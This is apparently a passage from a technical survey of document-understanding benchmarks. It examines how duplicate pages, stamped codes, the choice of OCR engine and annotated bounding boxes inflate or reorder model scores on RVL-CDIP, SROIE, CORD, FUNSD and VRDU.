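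Repetition also affects page classification. In their audit of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set. Some of these pairs are two scans of the same page. Others are the same form filled in twice, or the same circular letter sent to two people. They included this second group because a classifier can recognise a page's type mostly from its design.

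To find the copies, they took the ten most similar training pages for each test page and compared both the images and the text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method produced no false matches but missed about one true match in six, so the real share is probably above 35.2%. The share ranges from 2% of file folders to 69% of invoices and 82% of specifications. The validation set has almost the same overall rate as the test set, so the copies are spread throughout the collection, and splitting it at random again would not help.

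The trained models are 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages without a detected copy than on the whole test set. AlexNet scores 85.8% on those pages and 89.3% overall, which implies about 96% on the pages that do have a copy. The trained models' higher accuracy on the copied pages seems to come from training on the copies. Many of these pages are standard forms, which could be easier for any model, but the zero-shot models that read page images did about as well without them as with them.

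The effect is smaller than on SROIE, although both benchmarks have a lot of repetition. A classifier trained on about 20,000 pages per category can recognise most invoices without having seen a near-copy. Having seen the same address before helps an extraction model much more, because it has to find a shop's exact address.

### Stamped codes and wrong labels

The identification codes that the parties stamped on pages during the lawsuits also reveal some of the categories. Larson and Leach found a code on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be the same type of document, perhaps because the companies kept similar documents in the same files. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages start with a 5.

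Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, using their position, size and characters. It classified 69.2% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they painted over the codes on the test pages, the accuracy of the published version of Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, and the seven image models they had trained themselves lost between 3.1 and 4.8 points. Four zero-shot models that compare page images with captions became slightly more accurate, so removing the codes had not made the pages harder to recognise.

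DiT classifies pages almost as well without the codes if it is also trained without them. Its score drops from 92.8% to 89.4% when the codes are removed only from the test pages, but is 92.2% when they are removed from the training pages too. No one retrained Donut without the codes, so its 11-point loss shows how much the existing model relies on them, but not how well Donut could classify pages if it were trained without them.

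The codes help most where the label itself is doubtful. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong. No category fits 5.2% of the pages, a different category is correct for 3.8%, and several are correct for 1.5%. The letter category has the highest share of wrong labels, at 31%, often because the page is really a memo. Without the codes, the image models lose 11.6 to 18.3 points on test pages where no single category is clearly right, and at most 3.6 points on the rest. If a page doesn't look like its label, the model can still predict the label from the page's place in the archive.

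Once all these problems are fixed, the 13 models that Larson and Leach retrained are 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than before, because wrong labels had been lowering their scores. Correcting the labels raises LayoutLMv3 from 94.8% to 97.5%. Leaving out test pages with a near-copy then lowers it to 96.6%, and removing the codes lowers it to 96.5%.

Some of that gain comes from an easier test. Larson and Leach could assign a single correct category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 test pages with wrong or doubtful labels, and they removed the other 3,553. A mailroom can't remove the pages that fit no category, so the corrected score is a better measure of a model's performance on clear cases than on all incoming mail.

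Readers can't correct a published score by adding and subtracting the three effects. Pages without a near-copy have more label errors than pages with one (13.1% against 9.4%), so part of the apparent loss from removing copies is due to bad labels. Adding up the effects would underestimate the final accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

The ranking of the retrained models is fairly stable, with only 5 of 78 pairs clearly changing order. The defects distort their scores more than their order. The exception may be Donut, which had the highest original score but drops to 86.0% when only the test pages are corrected.

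### Which split suits which deployment?

Some tests should include templates the system has already seen. *CloudScan* (2017), which describes a commercial invoice reader, notes that a template is usually unique to one sender, and many companies receive invoices from the same senders for years. These companies benefit from a system that remembers where each supplier prints the total. *One-Shot Template Matching for Automatic Document Data Capture* (Dhakal, Munikar and Dahal, 2019) describes such a system. It needs one labelled document for each format, reuses the positions on later documents, and reached 86.4% accuracy on 595 real invoices. *DocILE 2023 Teaser* (2023) also argues that known layouts are common in practice and that a system must read them perfectly.

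Most invoices in a collection can come from regular suppliers even when most templates occur only once. If 900 suppliers send one invoice each and 100 suppliers send 100 each, and every supplier has its own template, 90% of the templates occur once, but 92% of the invoices come from the 100 regular suppliers. *DocReader* (2021) used 1.5 million invoices, and most of their templates occurred only once, but this does not show that most of the invoices had unique templates. *Chargrid* (2018) used different suppliers for training and testing, and acknowledged that this was stricter than necessary.

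What matters is the share of incoming documents that have a known template. If that share is s, a company can estimate its overall score as a weighted average:

F1 = s × F1 on known templates + (1 - s) × F1 on new templates

This is an approximation because F1 does not average exactly, but it works well if both groups have about the same number of fields per document. The table applies it to the registration forms in VRDU, with 200 training documents. The score for known templates comes from the mixed test.

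| Share of documents with a known template | FormNet | LayoutLMv2 | LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.5 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| 98% | 90.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| 50% | 83.9 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| 0% | 77.3 | 72.0 | 62.6 |

An accounts department with a fixed set of suppliers is near the top of the table, and a test that uses the same templates as the training data gives it a reasonable forecast. A service that reads receipts from any shop in the country is closer to the bottom and needs the test on unseen templates. The share of known templates can also affect the choice of model, since LayoutLMv3 beats LayoutLMv2 only if that share is more than about 94%.

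SROIE's official test suits a company that already knows the templates of three quarters of its documents, but nobody chose that proportion. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing separate scores for known and unseen templates so that users can apply their own weights. DocILE allows a finer division because Šimsa and colleagues drew a quarter of its test documents from new layouts, a quarter from layouts with one to three training examples, and half from layouts with more. The second group helps a company judge performance on invoices from suppliers who have sent only a few so far.

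The share of known templates falls as new suppliers arrive and rises again when someone labels those suppliers' first invoices and retrains the model. If nobody does this work, a score measured at installation can become too optimistic.

Tests on unseen templates often contain very few templates. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forms with tables, has 1,100 test pages from only 11 templates, with 100 pages each. A model that fails on one of these templates loses up to nine points. A more reliable result would require more templates, not more pages of the same 11 forms.

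## How much depends on where the text comes from?

VRDU's tests on known and unseen templates all used text from commercial OCR. A company might use a weaker OCR engine, extract the text from its PDF files, or send page images to a vision-language model. Each choice changes the model's input, even though the page is the same.

### Four versions of one page

| Input | Characters | Missing or extra text | Reading order |
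|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-corrected text | Correct | Very little | Set by the annotators or by a sorting rule |
| OCR output | Some misread | Faint words missing, smudges read as characters | Guessed by the engine, often wrongly in columns and tables |
| Text stored in a PDF | Usually exact, but garbled if the font's character codes are broken | Text inside pictures missing, hidden text included | The order in which the software stored it |
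| Page image | The model may misread them or substitute likelier ones | Small print lost at low resolution, some text invented | Left to the model |

Text from a born-digital PDF can be faulty even though it needs no character recognition, because the format is designed to control how a page looks. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains that PDFs order text by coordinates rather than reading order, that custom fonts can corrupt the characters, and that a scan saved as a PDF may contain no text at all. Programs that extract the text add other faults, and *AdaParse* (2025) lists extra spaces, scrambled words and dropped pages.

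Plain text extraction also loses formatting. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested 126 passages whose formatting matters, such as highlighted or struck-through words, in born-digital PDFs. Extraction found 107 of the passages but none of their formatting. In the extracted text, a crossed-out price would look as valid as the one that replaced it.

*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the text stored in PDFs is missing or garbled, using 150 clinical trial protocols. Depending on the task, this affected the needed text in up to 31.5% of the PDFs. The paper tested coding agents, which are language models that run programs and choose their own tools, so they could look at the page image or run OCR when the stored text was unusable. On the rules for who may join a trial, the seven leading agents scored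 3.8 to 6.0 F1 points lower on these PDFs than on the others. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B fell from 77.1 to 43.8. In 30% of the cases where it needed to see a page, it never obtained a page image or OCR text.

The two groups contain different protocols, so some of the gap may not be due to the stored text. On single pages with schedule tables, eight of the nine agents did better on the PDFs with unusable text.

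### Changing only the OCR engine

Because RVL-CDIP comes without text, Larson and Leach could measure how much the choice of OCR engine matters. They ran Tesseract 4.1.1 and Amazon Textract on all 400,000 pages, then trained four models on each engine's text with the same settings: BERT, RoBERTa, LayoutLM and a linear classifier based on weighted word counts. LayoutLM also used each engine's word positions. The table shows percent accuracy on the benchmark's test pages.

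| Model | Tesseract | Textract | Gain in points | Gain with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 81.96 | 90.23 | 8.27 | 7.86 |
| BERT | 86.66 | 92.54 | 5.88 | 5.75 |
| RoBERTa | 86.50 | 92.47 | 5.97 | 5.59 |
| LayoutLM | 89.39 | 93.50 | 4.11 | 4.56 |

Switching the OCR engine changes accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, more than the published gains from LayoutLM to LayoutLMv2 (0.82 points) and from LayoutLMv2 to LayoutLMv3 (0.19 points). A word-count model with Textract even beats LayoutLM with Tesseract, so two teams using different engines could conclude that counting words works better than a layout model. The four models rank in the same order whether they all use Textract or all use Tesseract.

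Tesseract and Textract produce very different text. Tesseract found 18% fewer words. The two share 85% to 89% of the words on a typical letter, memo, email or resume, but only 9% on a typical handwritten page. On scientific publications they share 71% of the words, yet 64% of the characters differ when the texts are compared in sequence, so part of the difference is in reading order. RVL-CDIP has no correct transcripts, so these figures can't show which engine is right on a given page.

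Some of Textract's advantage might also come from better reading of the codes stamped on the pages during the lawsuits. Larson and Leach estimate that the codes explain at most a third of the gain for the pre-trained models and none of it for the word counts.

Published comparisons rarely control for any of this. Larson and Leach found 23 papers that used an external OCR engine to get text for RVL-CDIP. Nineteen named the engine, and their choices included Tesseract, EasyOCR, Textract and several Microsoft services. None measured the quality of the text. If two of these papers report scores less than a point apart, the difference could easily come from the OCR.

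OCR doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. The three models with the highest published scores used EasyOCR or Tesseract, which are both free, so their lead doesn't come from an expensive engine. LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3 both used Microsoft engines, so the 0.19-point difference between them is a fairer comparison than most. The effect of OCR can also be much smaller than in the table. In the one paper that tested several engines, a model called UDoc scored 93.42% with Tesseract, 93.96% with EasyOCR and 94.10% with Google's engine. Unlike the four models in the table, UDoc also uses the page image, which may compensate for bad text.

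### Clean text and OCR text in extraction

A classifier can recognise an invoice even when half its words are garbled, but an extraction model has to return the exact total. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma) on the test documents of SROIE, CORD and FUNSD. Each model received either clean text built from the benchmark's annotations or the plain output of PaddleOCR, EasyOCR or Tesseract, with the same instructions and no examples. The table shows the percentage of fields for which both the name and the value were exactly right.

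| Benchmark | Model | Clean text | PaddleOCR | EasyOCR | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SROIE | Mean of five | 52.9 | 46.1 | 32.4 | 33.9 |
| SROIE | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 57.4 | 42.4 | 43.3 |
| CORD | Mean of five | 62.5 | 34.4 | 18.0 | 8.7 |
| CORD | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4 | 48.6 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| FUNSD | Mean of five | 36.1 | 22.1 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| FUNSD | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

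Even with PaddleOCR, the best of the three engines, the mean score is lower than with clean text by 7 points on SROIE, 14 on FUNSD and 28 on CORD, whose receipts are photographs. On SROIE, the models still find most fields but get more of the values wrong. Qwen returned over 99% of the field names with both clean text and PaddleOCR output, but its exact matches fell by 11 points with PaddleOCR.

In Anvari's experiment, results on clean text predicted the order of the models on OCR text fairly well, but predicted their scores poorly. Anvari reports that the best model changes in 10 of 27 comparisons between clean and OCR text, but six of those changes concern only the share of field names found. By exact match, Qwen loses first place in two of nine comparisons. Both are on FUNSD, and it loses one of them by 6.3% to 5.8% on 47 forms. Of the 90 pairs of models that can be compared by exact match,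 11 switch places, for an average Kendall's tau of about 0.76.

These losses are probably larger than a good production system would have. The models are small, and they received no word positions, so the text from a receipt's columns was run together. Anvari also switched off PaddleOCR's corrections for rotated and warped pages.

Clean text can also be poorly ordered. On FUNSD, four of the five models found more field names in PaddleOCR's text than in the clean text. Anvari had sorted the clean, annotated text into lines by a fixed rule, and PaddleOCR's order may have suited the models better.

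Colakoglu and colleagues kept the text source the same and changed its format. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each page as OCR text with coordinates, as Markdown, or as plain text with neither. On VRDU's registration forms, the average F1 was 65.0 with coordinates, 64.8 with Markdown and 63.2 with plain text. On FUNSD, it was 49.0 with Markdown and 41.4 with coordinates. Colakoglu and colleagues think Markdown suits FUNSD's short questions and answers, while converting the longer registration forms sometimes broke paragraphs and flattened tables.

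Despite the near-tie on the registration forms, the models ranked in the opposite order with Markdown than with OCR text. On known templates, GPT-4o led with OCR text at 67.0, followed by GPT-3.5 at 65.0 and Llama 3 at 64.0. With Markdown, Llama 3 led at 65.7, followed by GPT-3.5 at 64.7 and GPT-4o at 63.3. The same reversal occurred on unseen templates. The differences are small, but a team choosing the top scorer would have picked GPT-4o if it tested only OCR text and Llama 3 if it tested only Markdown.

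### From a misread digit to a wrong record

In the earlier invoice example, an OCR engine misreads a total of 1,250.00 as 1,260.00. The layout model finds the word "Total" to the left of the amount and correctly labels the amount as the total, so the finance system stores the wrong number. If the software adds up the items and gets 1,250.00, it can send the invoice to a person. This check would not catch a misread digit in the invoice number, because there is no sum to compare it with.

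Character accuracy is a weak guide to whether the extracted record is correct. At 99% accuracy, a page of 2,000 characters has 20 wrong ones. The record is still correct if all 20 are in the small print, but a single error in the total makes it wrong.

One can estimate the risk by assuming that errors are independent and equally likely for every character. A value with n characters is then completely right with probability 0.99ⁿ:

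- An eight-character total is right 92% of the time (0.99⁸).
- A record whose fields have 60 characters altogether is right 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

To get 99% of such records right, the engine could make only one error in about 6,000 characters. Real errors cluster on bad pages, so fewer records would contain an error than this calculation suggests. But errors may also affect important characters more often than the rest. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a benchmark of financial documents, found that digits, decimal points, signs and units were the most error-prone.

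*Key Coverage Matters* (2026) tested how text errors affect extraction by inserting random character errors into 1,242 clinical reports. The extraction model's F1 for exact values fell from 90.6 with no errors to 63.2 with 2.5% of characters wrong and 48.1 with 5% wrong. A more lenient score that accepts partial overlap also fell, from 97.1 to 71.0 at the 2.5% level, so the model was missing whole fields as well as copying misspelled values. Artificial errors spread evenly over a page are harsher than most real ones, so these numbers shouldn't be used to predict production results.

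A language model can also make an OCR error harder to notice. On one SROIE receipt dated 7/6/2016, PaddleOCR read the date as "7/0z018", which a simple format check would have caught. Anvari found that Qwen changed this to 7/02/2018, a wrong date that passes the check.

Text in the wrong order can make an extracted record wrong even when every character is read correctly. On a CORD receipt, PaddleOCR moved the prices relative to the products in its output, and Qwen assigned three products the wrong price. Checking that the extracted values appear on the page would not catch the mistake, because each price was on the receipt.

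### Why benchmarks still use clean text

Wang and colleagues require the same OCR text for every model so that a better OCR engine isn't mistaken for a better model. Larson and Leach found that the choice of engine mattered more than the choice between BERT and LayoutLM, which supports this requirement. Anyone who wants to improve the extraction step needs to keep the OCR text constant.

A buyer's invoices, by contrast, arrive without clean text, and every wrong record costs the company money, whichever component caused it. The buyer therefore needs a test of the whole system. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes testing how well a system recovers usable information from the page, while still measuring each component separately.

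Testing with both inputs also shows whether to spend money on better OCR or better extraction. On CORD, Qwen2.5-7B gets 87.4% of the fields right from clean text and 48.6% from PaddleOCR's text, so better OCR could gain almost 39 points. On FUNSD, it gets only 50.4% right from clean text. A company with forms like those would still have about half its fields wrong even with perfect OCR, and should look for a better extraction model or one that uses the layout.

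### Do models that read the image avoid the problem?

With a VLM, there is no OCR engine to choose and no garbled text to pass on, but the model still has to recognise the characters, and some models do this much better than others. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on about 1,000 business documents from the software company SAP. The comparison was split evenly between supply-chain and financial documents. The table shows the mean F1 of the two groups for five of the models. The OCR text came from SAP's own engine.

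| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Pixtral Large beats Nova Pro by more than six points with OCR text but loses to it by more than eight with images. Across all 11 models, scores range from 66.0 to 74.1 with OCR text and from 50.1 to 76.8 with images, so the choice of model matters much more when the model has to read the text from the image. The best input also depends on the documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8.9 points higher with images than with OCR text on the supply-chain documents, but 3.4 points lower on the financial ones.

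The errors also differ. With images, one model read the part number KL-840I as KL-8401. With OCR text, a model took a quantity from the neighbouring row because the text no longer showed clearly which numbers belonged together.

These models are old by now, and there is good evidence that images can be the better input. GPT-4o scored 90.2 on VRDU's registration forms from page images. With text, Colakoglu and colleagues got 79.8 from it after tuning the settings one at a time, at less than a tenth of the cost. Trying every combination of text settings raised the average of their three text models only from 78.3 to 80.1. In Lin and colleagues' test on schedule tables, the six strongest agents, which could combine stored text, OCR and images, scored between 84.3 and 90.0, while the best specialised document reader scored 71.7. However, *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding*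 (2025) notes that small text requires large images, which are expensive to process.

The more worrying problem is that a VLM may write what should be on the page rather than what is there. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) asked models to copy incorrect handwritten equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533. Sometimes a model wrote 333, the correct product. Misreading a digit can also produce the correct answer by chance, so they used each model's ordinary digit confusions to estimate how often this would happen. Nine of the ten open models wrote the correct answer clearly more than twice as often as estimated. The ten models corrected between 0.9% and 8.0% of the wrong equations they read.

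Newer commercial models also correct equations when copying them. GPT-6 Luna corrected 3.4% of the equations and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 1.2%, both more than chance would explain. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 1.1%, too few to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, the ten open models could read a digit correctly when asked for it alone, then change it when they copied the whole equation, so an inability to read the digit doesn't explain the change.

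A model could make the same mistake on an invoice whose items don't add up to the printed total. If it replaced the total with the correct sum, the record would pass the arithmetic check and nobody would notice the supplier's error. The experiment didn't include invoices, so how often this happens is unknown.

Conventional OCR seems less prone to guessing text from context. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) changed individual characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. All five VLMs they tested strayed further from the printed text than two conventional OCR systems did. Modern invoices are easier to read than Ancient Greek, but they contain many part and account numbers, which a model can't guess from context.

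Common benchmarks would hardly show the difference. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) points out that DocVQA and OmniDocBench were not designed to detect silent corrections. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) notes that many benchmarks consist mostly of clean, modern pages, where the likely word is usually the right one, so a higher score may come partly from better guessing.

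## How can the grouping of words into boxes give away the answer?

In addition to clean characters, FUNSD and CORD supply groups of words made by annotators, with one bounding box per group. These groups are the entities that a model has to find, so the boxes show where each entity starts and ends. A deployed system doesn't get this help, because an OCR engine groups words by their position on the page, regardless of meaning.

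### How a layout model encodes position

A layout model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *LayoutLMv3*, combine three kinds of information for each token:

- the text of the token
- its place in the sequence (first, second, third and so on)
- its bounding box, with the horizontal position, vertical position, width and height encoded separately after scaling to the size of the page

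The model relates the tokens to each other and to small patches of the page image, then predicts a tag for each token. In the usual scheme, the first token of a question gets the tag B-question (B for beginning), later tokens of that question get I-question (I for inside), and a token outside every entity gets O. The tags therefore mark where an entity starts and ends as well as its type.

LayoutLM and LayoutLMv2 give every word its own box. Li, Bi and colleagues (2021) noticed that LayoutLM split the answer "LORILLARD ENTITIES" into two entities. To signal which words belong together, their model, *StructuralLM*, gives all the words in a cell of a form the same box. It scored 85.14 on FUNSD, against 78.95 for a LayoutLM of about the same size. Without the shared boxes in pre-training, it scored 80.24. LayoutLMv3 also gives all the words in a segment the same box, because they usually belong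 together in meaning.

This is reasonable when the segments come from an OCR engine, as they did in the pre-training of both models. In FUNSD, however, they come from the annotators. Each entity has one bounding box, according to *LayoutLM* (2019). When words share a box, all the words in one entity have the same coordinates, and the next entity has different ones. The same is true of CORD.

### Two entities on one printed line

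In FUNSD, the question "Registration No." has the answer "533". We assume here that both are on one printed line. The table gives invented left and right edges for three kinds of box. The top and bottom edges are the same throughout.

| Word | Word box | Annotated block | OCR line | Correct tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 100–210 | 100–245 | 100–290 | B-question |
| No. | 216–245 | 100–245 | 100–290 | I-question |
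| 533 | 260–290 | 260–290 | 100–290 | B-answer |

If the boxes are annotated blocks, a rule that starts a new entity whenever the box changes can find the entity boundaries without using the text. It groups "Registration" and "No." together and starts a new entity at "533". With the OCR engine's line box, the same rule returns a single entity, "Registration No. 533", and with word boxes it returns three.

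The rule doesn't reveal which entity is the question, so a model still has to learn that from the words and the layout. But under strict scoring, an entity with the wrong boundaries counts as an error even if its type is right, so knowing the boundaries is a large advantage.

An OCR engine's boxes cause the opposite error when an answer has several lines. *ReLayout* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a form where the answer to "Plaintiff's counsel" consists of a law firm, a lawyer's name, two lines of address and a phone number. The annotators drew one box around all five lines. An OCR engine returns a box for each line, so the rule would produce five answers.

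### What the shared boxes are worth

Tu, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *LayoutMask* by pre-training and fine-tuning their model separately with each kind of position. They varied both the boxes and the numbering of the words, which either ran through the whole page or restarted at 1 in each segment. The table shows F1 averaged over ten runs.

| Numbering | Boxes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE |
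|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | Word | 82.17 | 95.95 | 96.02 |
| Whole page | Segment | 91.61 | 96.69 | 96.20 |
| Restarts in each segment | Word | 91.65 | 95.86 | 96.54 |
| Restarts in each segment | Segment | 92.30 | 96.68 | 96.56 |

On FUNSD, segment boxes raise the score by 9.4 points when the numbering runs continuously through the page. Restarting the numbering raises it just as much, even with word boxes, because a 1 marks the start of an entity as clearly as a new box does. Removing the segment boxes but keeping the restarted numbering therefore leaves the leak in place.

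The effect on CORD is below one point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that receipts are simpler because most of their entities fit on one line. SROIE also hardly changes, because its boxes surround lines of text that the annotators did not match to the four fields.

### The same forms with separate segments and entities

In *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the 199 pages of FUNSD and revised the annotations by hand. They first corrected the words and boxes, cut every multi-line block into one-line segments, and joined segments that were very close together. This gave roughly the segments an OCR engine would return. They then marked the entities by meaning, for example by joining a paragraph that FUNSD had split into two answers. In the new dataset, EC-FUNSD (entity-centric FUNSD), a segment can contain two entities, and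 an entity can run over several segments.

They trained two sizes of LayoutLMv3 as well as GeoLayoutLM, a layout model pre-trained to learn how pieces of text are positioned relative to each other. The table shows F1 for finding and labelling entities. "Usual boxes" are each dataset's segment boxes. For "shifted boxes", they split the segment boxes at random points, rotated them by up to five degrees and moved each edge by a random amount.

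| Model | Dataset | Usual boxes | Word boxes, test only | Word boxes, training and test | Shifted boxes, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 base | FUNSD | 90.85 | 22.75 | 81.06 | 61.41 |
| LayoutLMv3 base | EC-FUNSD | 82.30 | 50.53 | 79.74 | 64.03 |
| LayoutLMv3 large | FUNSD | 91.70 | 19.92 | 83.23 | 60.67 |
| LayoutLMv3 large | EC-FUNSD | 83.88 | 42.48 | 83.25 | 69.36 |
| GeoLayoutLM | FUNSD | 91.10 | 19.47 | 81.70 | 90.12 |
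| GeoLayoutLM | EC-FUNSD | 83.62 | 38.04 | 82.38 | 82.93 |

With the usual boxes, the three models score 7.48 to 8.55 points lower on EC-FUNSD than on FUNSD. Their scores for linking questions to answers fall by only 1.2 to 2.3 points.

The base version of LayoutLMv3 falls from 90.85 to 22.75 when trained on FUNSD's segment boxes but tested with word boxes. A model that has learned to start a new entity whenever the box changes would start one at almost every word, which probably explains much of this drop. A company could accidentally cause the same failure by fine-tuning a model on annotated blocks and then connecting an OCR engine that returns only word boxes. Retraining with word boxes brings the score back up to 81.06, which is a better estimate of what the model can do on such forms when annotators haven't grouped the words.

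The largest losses are on complex entities, which run over several rows or columns or have other text between their parts. LayoutLMv3 base finds 83.97% of them on FUNSD but only 53.29% on EC-FUNSD. The larger version and GeoLayoutLM do slightly better on EC-FUNSD, at 59.53% and 58.79%. This weakness doesn't show on FUNSD because a paragraph in a single box is as easy to delimit as a single word.

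Complex entities make up only about 8% of EC-FUNSD, so they can't account for the whole drop. If they are as common in the test pages as in the full datasets, LayoutLMv3's recall on all other entities also fell, from about 92% to 87%. Complex entities may be much more common in other documents. They make up 24% of SROIE, where most addresses take up several lines.

### Does the best model stay the best?

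The three models rank in the same order on FUNSD and EC-FUNSD: LayoutLMv3 large, GeoLayoutLM, LayoutLMv3 base. A buyer who chose among them using FUNSD would have expected too high a score but picked the same model. This is weak evidence that FUNSD ranks models reliably, because the top two are only 0.26 points apart on EC-FUNSD. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models* (2024), GeoLayoutLM's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 over three training runs, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

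The models differ much more when the boxes are shifted. On FUNSD, GeoLayoutLM loses about 1 point, while LayoutLMv3 base loses 29 and the large version 31. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute GeoLayoutLM's stability to its pre-training, which included distortions similar to those in this test. It may cope less well with other changes. When only the test data uses word boxes, it scores lowest of the three models on both datasets.

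Jiang and colleagues compared models that depend on annotated groups with models that don't, and found a clear change in the ranking. They ran two OCR engines on the forms, then trained and tested four models on each engine's output. Their own model, ReLayout, uses word boxes and learns during pre-training which segments are likely to belong together. The table shows F1 on FUNSD, calculated over words instead of whole entities.

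| Model | Boxes | Official annotations | Microsoft OCR | PaddleOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutMask | Segment | 92.91 | 73.61 | 71.15 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Segment | 90.29 | 81.46 | 80.27 |
| ReLayout | Word | 84.64 | 83.13 | 82.87 |
| LayoutLMv2 | Word | 82.76 | 80.13 | 78.69 |

The model that scores best on the official annotations scores worst with either engine. Only two of the six pairs of models keep their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of -0.33. LayoutLMv3's lead over LayoutLMv2 shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.3 with Microsoft's engine, so most of its apparent improvement over LayoutLMv2 on FUNSD came from the annotated boxes.

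Misread characters explain very little of LayoutLMv3's loss. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the annotated groups with Microsoft's segments, LayoutLMv3 scored 81.61. Using Microsoft's words as well lowered the score by another 0.15 points.

LayoutMask uses the groups for both its boxes and its numbering, so it makes sense that it loses the most. It also loses 14.7 points on CORD with Microsoft's engine, although Tu and colleagues found that using word boxes lowered its score there by less than one point. The losses may differ because an OCR segment can join a product and its price, whereas word boxes keep them apart. The size of LayoutMask's loss is uncertain, since Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own model. Other researchers also found that LayoutMask scored lower than LayoutLMv3 on OCR output, but by a much smaller margin.

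### Words in the wrong order

Annotated groups also put the words in the right order. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Order Matters*, show why this matters with a table that has two column headings, "NAME OF ACCOUNT" and "# OF STORES SUPPLIED". The second heading takes up two lines. An OCR engine returns three segments in this order:

1. # OF STORES
2. NAME OF ACCOUNT
3. SUPPLIED

Even a perfect model couldn't mark both headings correctly here with ordinary tags, because those tags can only represent an entity whose words follow one another. If "SUPPLIED" gets an I tag, it joins the wrong heading and produces "NAME OF ACCOUNT SUPPLIED". With a B tag it becomes a third heading, and with an O tag it is left out of the headings.

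FUNSD and CORD don't test for this problem, since each entity is given as one segment with its words already in order. Tu and colleagues randomly swapped segments on the same line in the test documents, and the scores on FUNSD and CORD barely changed. On SROIE, where an address can span several segments, swapping segments in 10% of the lines lowered F1 for addresses from 96.5 to 91.7, and swapping in 30% lowered it to 88.1.

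To test models on realistic word orders, Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran PaddleOCR on the images of FUNSD and CORD and relabeled the entities by hand as sequences of words. The new datasets, FUNSD-r and CORD-r, have 199 and 999 documents. In the OCR engine's order, the words of an entity are consecutive for 95.74% of the entities in FUNSD-r and 92.10% of those in CORD-r, and an ordinary tagger can't find the rest.

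The researchers' alternative, Token Path Prediction, doesn't need the words to be in order. For each type of entity, it considers every pair of tokens and predicts whether the second directly follows the first within an entity. In the example, it should predict links from "#" to "OF", from that "OF" to "STORES", and from "STORES" to "SUPPLIED". The program then follows the links to read the heading, even though three other words come between them.

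The table shows F1 for whole entities. In the middle row, a separate model put the words into a better order before the tagger received them. That model also used Token Path Prediction, but to predict the order of all the words on the page.

| Method | FUNSD-r, LayoutLMv3 | FUNSD-r, LayoutMask | CORD-r, LayoutLMv3 | CORD-r, LayoutMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tagger | 78.77 | 77.10 | 82.72 | 81.84 |
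| Tagger after reordering | 79.72 | 80.70 | 83.24 | 81.90 |
| Token Path Prediction | 80.40 | 78.19 | 91.85 | 89.34 |

Token Path Prediction improves on the ordinary tagger by 7.5 to 9.1 points on CORD-r but only by 1.1 to 1.6 on FUNSD-r, perhaps partly because more entities are broken up in CORD-r. With LayoutLMv3, the gain on CORD-r is slightly larger than the share of broken entities. This is possible because a stray word can also cause errors in a neighbouring entity, as "SUPPLIED" does in "NAME OF ACCOUNT".

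Reordering can also make results worse. LayoutReader, an older model for predicting reading order, reduced the share of unbroken entities in CORD-r to 82.10%, and LayoutLMv3's score fell to 70.33. Training Token Path Prediction on FUNSD-r took about two and a half times as long as training an ordinary tagger.

These scores are probably still somewhat optimistic, because Zhang, Guo and colleagues discarded text that the OCR engine had recognised with low confidence, as well as entities they could no longer match to its output. In production, a company still needs an invoice number that the engine missed.

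### Could something else explain the drop?

EC-FUNSD differs from FUNSD in some of its labels as well as in its boxes. Of FUNSD's 8,529 entities, 8,207 are unchanged, and the revision added 191 new ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 96.96% between the two sets of entities, so a system that reproduced FUNSD's entities perfectly would lose about three points when scored against EC-FUNSD's. That is too small to account for a drop of 7.48 to 8.55 points, but the label changes could explain part of the drop if EC-FUNSD's entities were also harder to learn.

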